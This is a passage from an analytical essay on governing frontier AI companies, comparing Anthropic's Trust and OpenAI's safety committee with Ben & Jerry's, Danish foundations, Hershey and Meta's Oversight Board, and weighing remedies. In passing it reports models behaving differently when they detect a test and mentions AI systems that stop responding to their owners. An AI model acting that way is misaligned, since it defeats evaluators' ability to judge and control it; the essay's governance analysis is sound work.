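The chapter relies mainly on that one crisis and describes its explanation as speculative. Shares can also make employees cautious, because a disaster could leave their holdings worthless. Anthropic's listing may have opposing effects. Staff who can sell their shares depend less on the company's distant future, but they will also see what a delay costs them the same day.

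Competition may be a stronger cause of drift than investors or staff. Hart and Zingales consider two rivals, one of which has already chosen the dirty technology. If the other stays clean, it may lose the market and the damage will happen anyway. If it pollutes too, it may do less damage than its rival and make money. They ask whether it is acceptable to "do bad things yourself if others would do them anyway", and leave the question open. They find that falling prices in a market with many competitors can make restraint easier, because the dirty choice earns less and so a company gives up less by staying clean. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so the two-rival case is the closer comparison.

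In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause, and both companies' rules on marginal risk allow for that reasoning. Owning no shares does not help trustees resist the argument, because it does not depend on greed and a disinterested person may find it as persuasive as an investor does.

### The risk of doing too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter accept that people appointed to guard a company's mission may do too little. They argue that these people may also do too much, because they have no stake in the company and do not answer to its investors.

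Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, override it to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced against Unilever's wishes that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the manufacturer what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

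Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and may have made the company less safe. Two cases are very little evidence, and the dismissal fits imperfectly because the later review found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. But both cases illustrate how a body that takes a drastic step against determined opponents can lose both its influence and the outcome it wanted.

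Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's pre-listing structure, in which a large supermajority of investors could end the Trust. AI Lab Watch had criticised this power in 2024 because the threat of its use might keep the trustees quiet. Both sides think the power makes trustees more careful, but they disagree about whether trustees are more likely to be too timid or too bold. The Trust's known record supports the worry about timidity, since the Trust has left seats empty for long periods and has not publicly confronted the company. If Mowshowitz is right that the power has passed to the founders and employees, it no longer protects the outside investors Fried and Reiter had in mind.

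### Information, accountability and speed

Gadinis divides a company's self-regulation into choosing principles, applying them and monitoring the results, and thinks Anthropic is weakest at monitoring. He points out that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to Enron and FTX, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did. Trustees are more like outsiders, because they usually hear about a failed test only if someone who knows about it tells them.

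A right to information helps trustees when managers hide things, but not when the managers don't know either. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes because Claude writes most of its code.

Critics also ask who will act if the trustees are lax. The best defence of letting trustees choose their own successors is that anyone else who might choose those successors also has interests. Shareholders want returns, and an elected official may want votes. Hart and Zingales add that self-appointing boards at charities usually follow the founder's wishes, though the Ford Foundation is an exception. They are less hopeful about companies, where a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers.

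Speed is a more serious problem for a body that acts mainly by choosing directors, because finding and appointing replacements can take weeks, while a release takes a day. Defenders can reply that directors who expect to lose their seats will change course before anyone removes them, which is how shareholders influence most boards. The threat works only if the directors believe the trustees will find out in time and are willing to use their power.

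Tallarita warns that even if a body can act at once, its power to decide what a company does with its property is of little use if that property is an AI system that no longer responds to its owner. He thinks governments need controls on AI like those on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as saying that innovations in corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

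### Danish companies owned by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder donated the shares late in life. Under Danish law the founder cannot take them back. The foundation's directors generally choose their own successors, receive fixed pay and rarely if ever own shares in the company. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of the value of its stock market. These companies include Maersk, the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, which its foundation has controlled since 1882.

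Hansmann and Thomsen summarise the research as finding that foundation-owned companies are roughly as profitable as comparable companies, although conventional economic theory predicts that they should do badly because the people in charge gain nothing personally when profits rise. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, studied the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the others. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies also replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) puts their lifespan at five times that of other companies.

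That last figure probably exaggerates what foundations do for a company. A founder who sets one up at the end of a career hands over a business that has already lasted for decades, whereas many ordinary companies fail young. Successful companies may also be more likely to end up with a foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that fair comparisons are hard because, in several industries, the foundation-owned companies are much larger than any others. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, also helped fund the research project behind the 2018 survival study, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum*.

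Hansmann and Thomsen tried to avoid the comparison problem by studying differences among 110 foundation-owned companies. They scored each foundation on how much its structure encouraged directors to think like "virtual owners" and concentrate on the company's performance, especially its profits. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, a closely related study of 113 companies from 2003 to 2008, focuses on how separate the foundation is from the company's management.

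The link may exist because separation keeps the foundation's directors from falling under the managers' influence, or because it helps them identify with the role the founder gave them. Hansmann and Thomsen find the second explanation more promising but cannot clearly distinguish the two with their data. If separation works by limiting managers' influence, the large overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a weakness. If it works by helping directors identify with their role, Anthropic's one-year terms may be too short for trustees to grow into theirs, as the Harvard Law Review chapter suggests, although trustees can renew their terms indefinitely.

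The Danish record is good evidence that people without a personal stake can oversee a large business competently. It is much weaker evidence that they would hold back a profitable product to protect strangers, because the studies measure profit, debt and survival. Many of the foundations also have a first duty to make the company succeed. For example, the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, ranks continuing the business ahead of charity. The foundations own shares as well as votes, so higher profits give them more money for their causes. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation but not of Anthropic's Trust.

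Denmark also supervises these foundations and makes them publish annual reports. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* cautions that enforcement varies between countries.

The low debt of foundation-owned companies may be their most useful lesson for AI developers. A company with few payments due can afford to wait, but Anthropic has committed to large payments for years ahead.

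### The Hershey sale of 2002

The Milton Hershey School Trust, which funds a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, has held most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company for nearly a century, according to Hansmann and Thomsen. In 2002 it had about 77% of the votes, and more than half of its wealth was in Hershey shares. The trustees decided to look for a buyer so that the school would depend less on one company. When the news came out on 25 July, the share price rose by about a quarter.

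Workers, residents and former pupils feared that a new owner would cut jobs and close factories, and they campaigned to "Derail the Sale". Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, then running for governor, asked the court that supervises charitable trusts to step in. On 4 September a judge temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, and gave up the plan. Most of them left within months. The state also passed a law requiring trustees in such cases to consider the effect on the community and notify the attorney general before selling.

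Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which the school's trust lost about $850 million. If they are right, the official responsible for protecting the charity made it considerably poorer to protect the town.

The state took about six weeks to stop the trustees. That is very fast for a legal dispute, and the judge could act in time because a sale of that size takes months. Six weeks would be too slow for most model releases, because a company can release a model before anyone outside has heard of it.

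The opponents of the sale also knew what they stood to lose, lived near one another and could vote for or against the attorney general. People whom a future AI model might harm do not know that they are the ones at risk, and many live in other countries. A state could intervene in the same way at OpenAI's nonprofit, but it would need a different legal ground to intervene at Anthropic's Trust.

### Meta's Oversight Board

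Meta, then called Facebook, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 the company committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays for the board's members and staff, and it added $150 million in 2022. The board cannot choose Meta's directors, but if it rules that a post should go up or come down, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on wider policy, and Meta must respond to them publicly.

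In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video it had left up in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the board complained that Meta had acted hastily and departed from its usual procedure, but had no power to reverse the changes.

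Even for its binding decisions, the board relies on Meta for information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Meta declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. Some of the unanswered questions were about how the platform's design had affected the spread of Trump's posts, which an outsider could not find out alone.

Meta's compliance with the Oversight Board's rulings is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey an order to hold back an important model. Obeying a ruling on one post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a model could cost a developer billions of dollars. The board also usually acts after publication, when Meta can still restore a post that it wrongly deleted. A developer cannot take back help that its model has already given to someone building a weapon.

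The board's funding and openness would transfer better. It has its own staff, and it publishes its decisions and tracks Meta's responses, so anyone can count how often Meta rejects its advice. Outsiders cannot do this for Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The funding does not fully guarantee the board's independence, though, because a fund that covers only a few years leaves the board hoping for more money.

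### Proposed remedies

Several proposed changes would address the weaknesses in information, accountability and speed. The table compares them with the powers the two AI bodies already have.

| Remedy | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's SSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules | Trust agreement filed in October 2026 | Agreement with California published, contract with the company still private |
| Independent staff and budget | Can request resources from the company | The Foundation is entitled to staff, but none are known to work for the committee |
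| Direct access to evaluators | Can request a review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers | No published arrangement |
| Power to delay a release | Only through its approval of certain Risk Reports | Yes |
| Outside enforcement | Mainly the company, the founders' company and very large shareholders | Attorneys general of two states |

Publishing the rules is the easiest change, and Anthropic has largely done so. But the public cannot learn from the rules alone how a body behaves. A yearly count of the trustees' requests, objections and refusals would give the public more information without exposing trade secrets or details that could help an attacker.

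A separate budget would also cost little. Meta started its board with $130 million, which is less than 0.2% of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. If the company gave the trustees an endowment it could not take back, they could hire researchers whose careers did not depend on the company's managers.

Those researchers would still need evidence. If METR or a similar organisation sent its findings to the trustees and management at the same time, managers could not hold back bad news. The evaluators would be freer to criticise if the trustees signed their contracts, because the company could not end their access after an unwelcome report. These arrangements would give someone outside management a reason to look for models that behave well only during tests, though they would not solve that problem.

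A power to impose short delays is the most direct answer to the problem of speed. The Trust could, for example, have the right to hold each new model for up to 30 days, after which the directors would decide. The Hershey court order similarly kept things as they were while people examined the evidence. A fixed limit would also meet part of Fried and Reiter's concern, since the trustees could not ruin the company by refusing to give way. The right would have to cover wide internal use as well as public release, and the trustees would need to hear about each model in advance. A rival might gain a month, which is a drawback if that rival is less careful.

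Outside enforcement matters most if the trustees never use their powers. The Trust's terms could name a university or a charity concerned with AI safety as an enforcer. An attorney general has more authority, but the Hershey case shows that an elected official may put local voters first. State officials can also change their position. A scholar who co-wrote the Ben & Jerry's paper told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

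*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing what employees gain from a risky release. A developer could give its staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if accidents happened, with a body like the Trust judging the results. It could also pay staff in cash and raise money through bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission. The chapter concedes that safety is hard to measure, that some harm would appear long after the shares had been paid out, and that few investors would buy such bonds.

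Fan and Nguyen, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology (2025), propose that the law require AI startups to set up a board safety committee. This would change more at developers without one than at Anthropic, which already has one. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, looks to earlier technologies that could both improve lives and cause massive harm for lessons on companies' internal governance and outside regulation. Tallarita recommends directors with more varied views and more distance from the company, but only as an interim aid until governments act.

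Unlike anything a single company can adopt, a legal requirement also applies to the company's rivals, which weakens the argument that someone else will release the dangerous model anyway.
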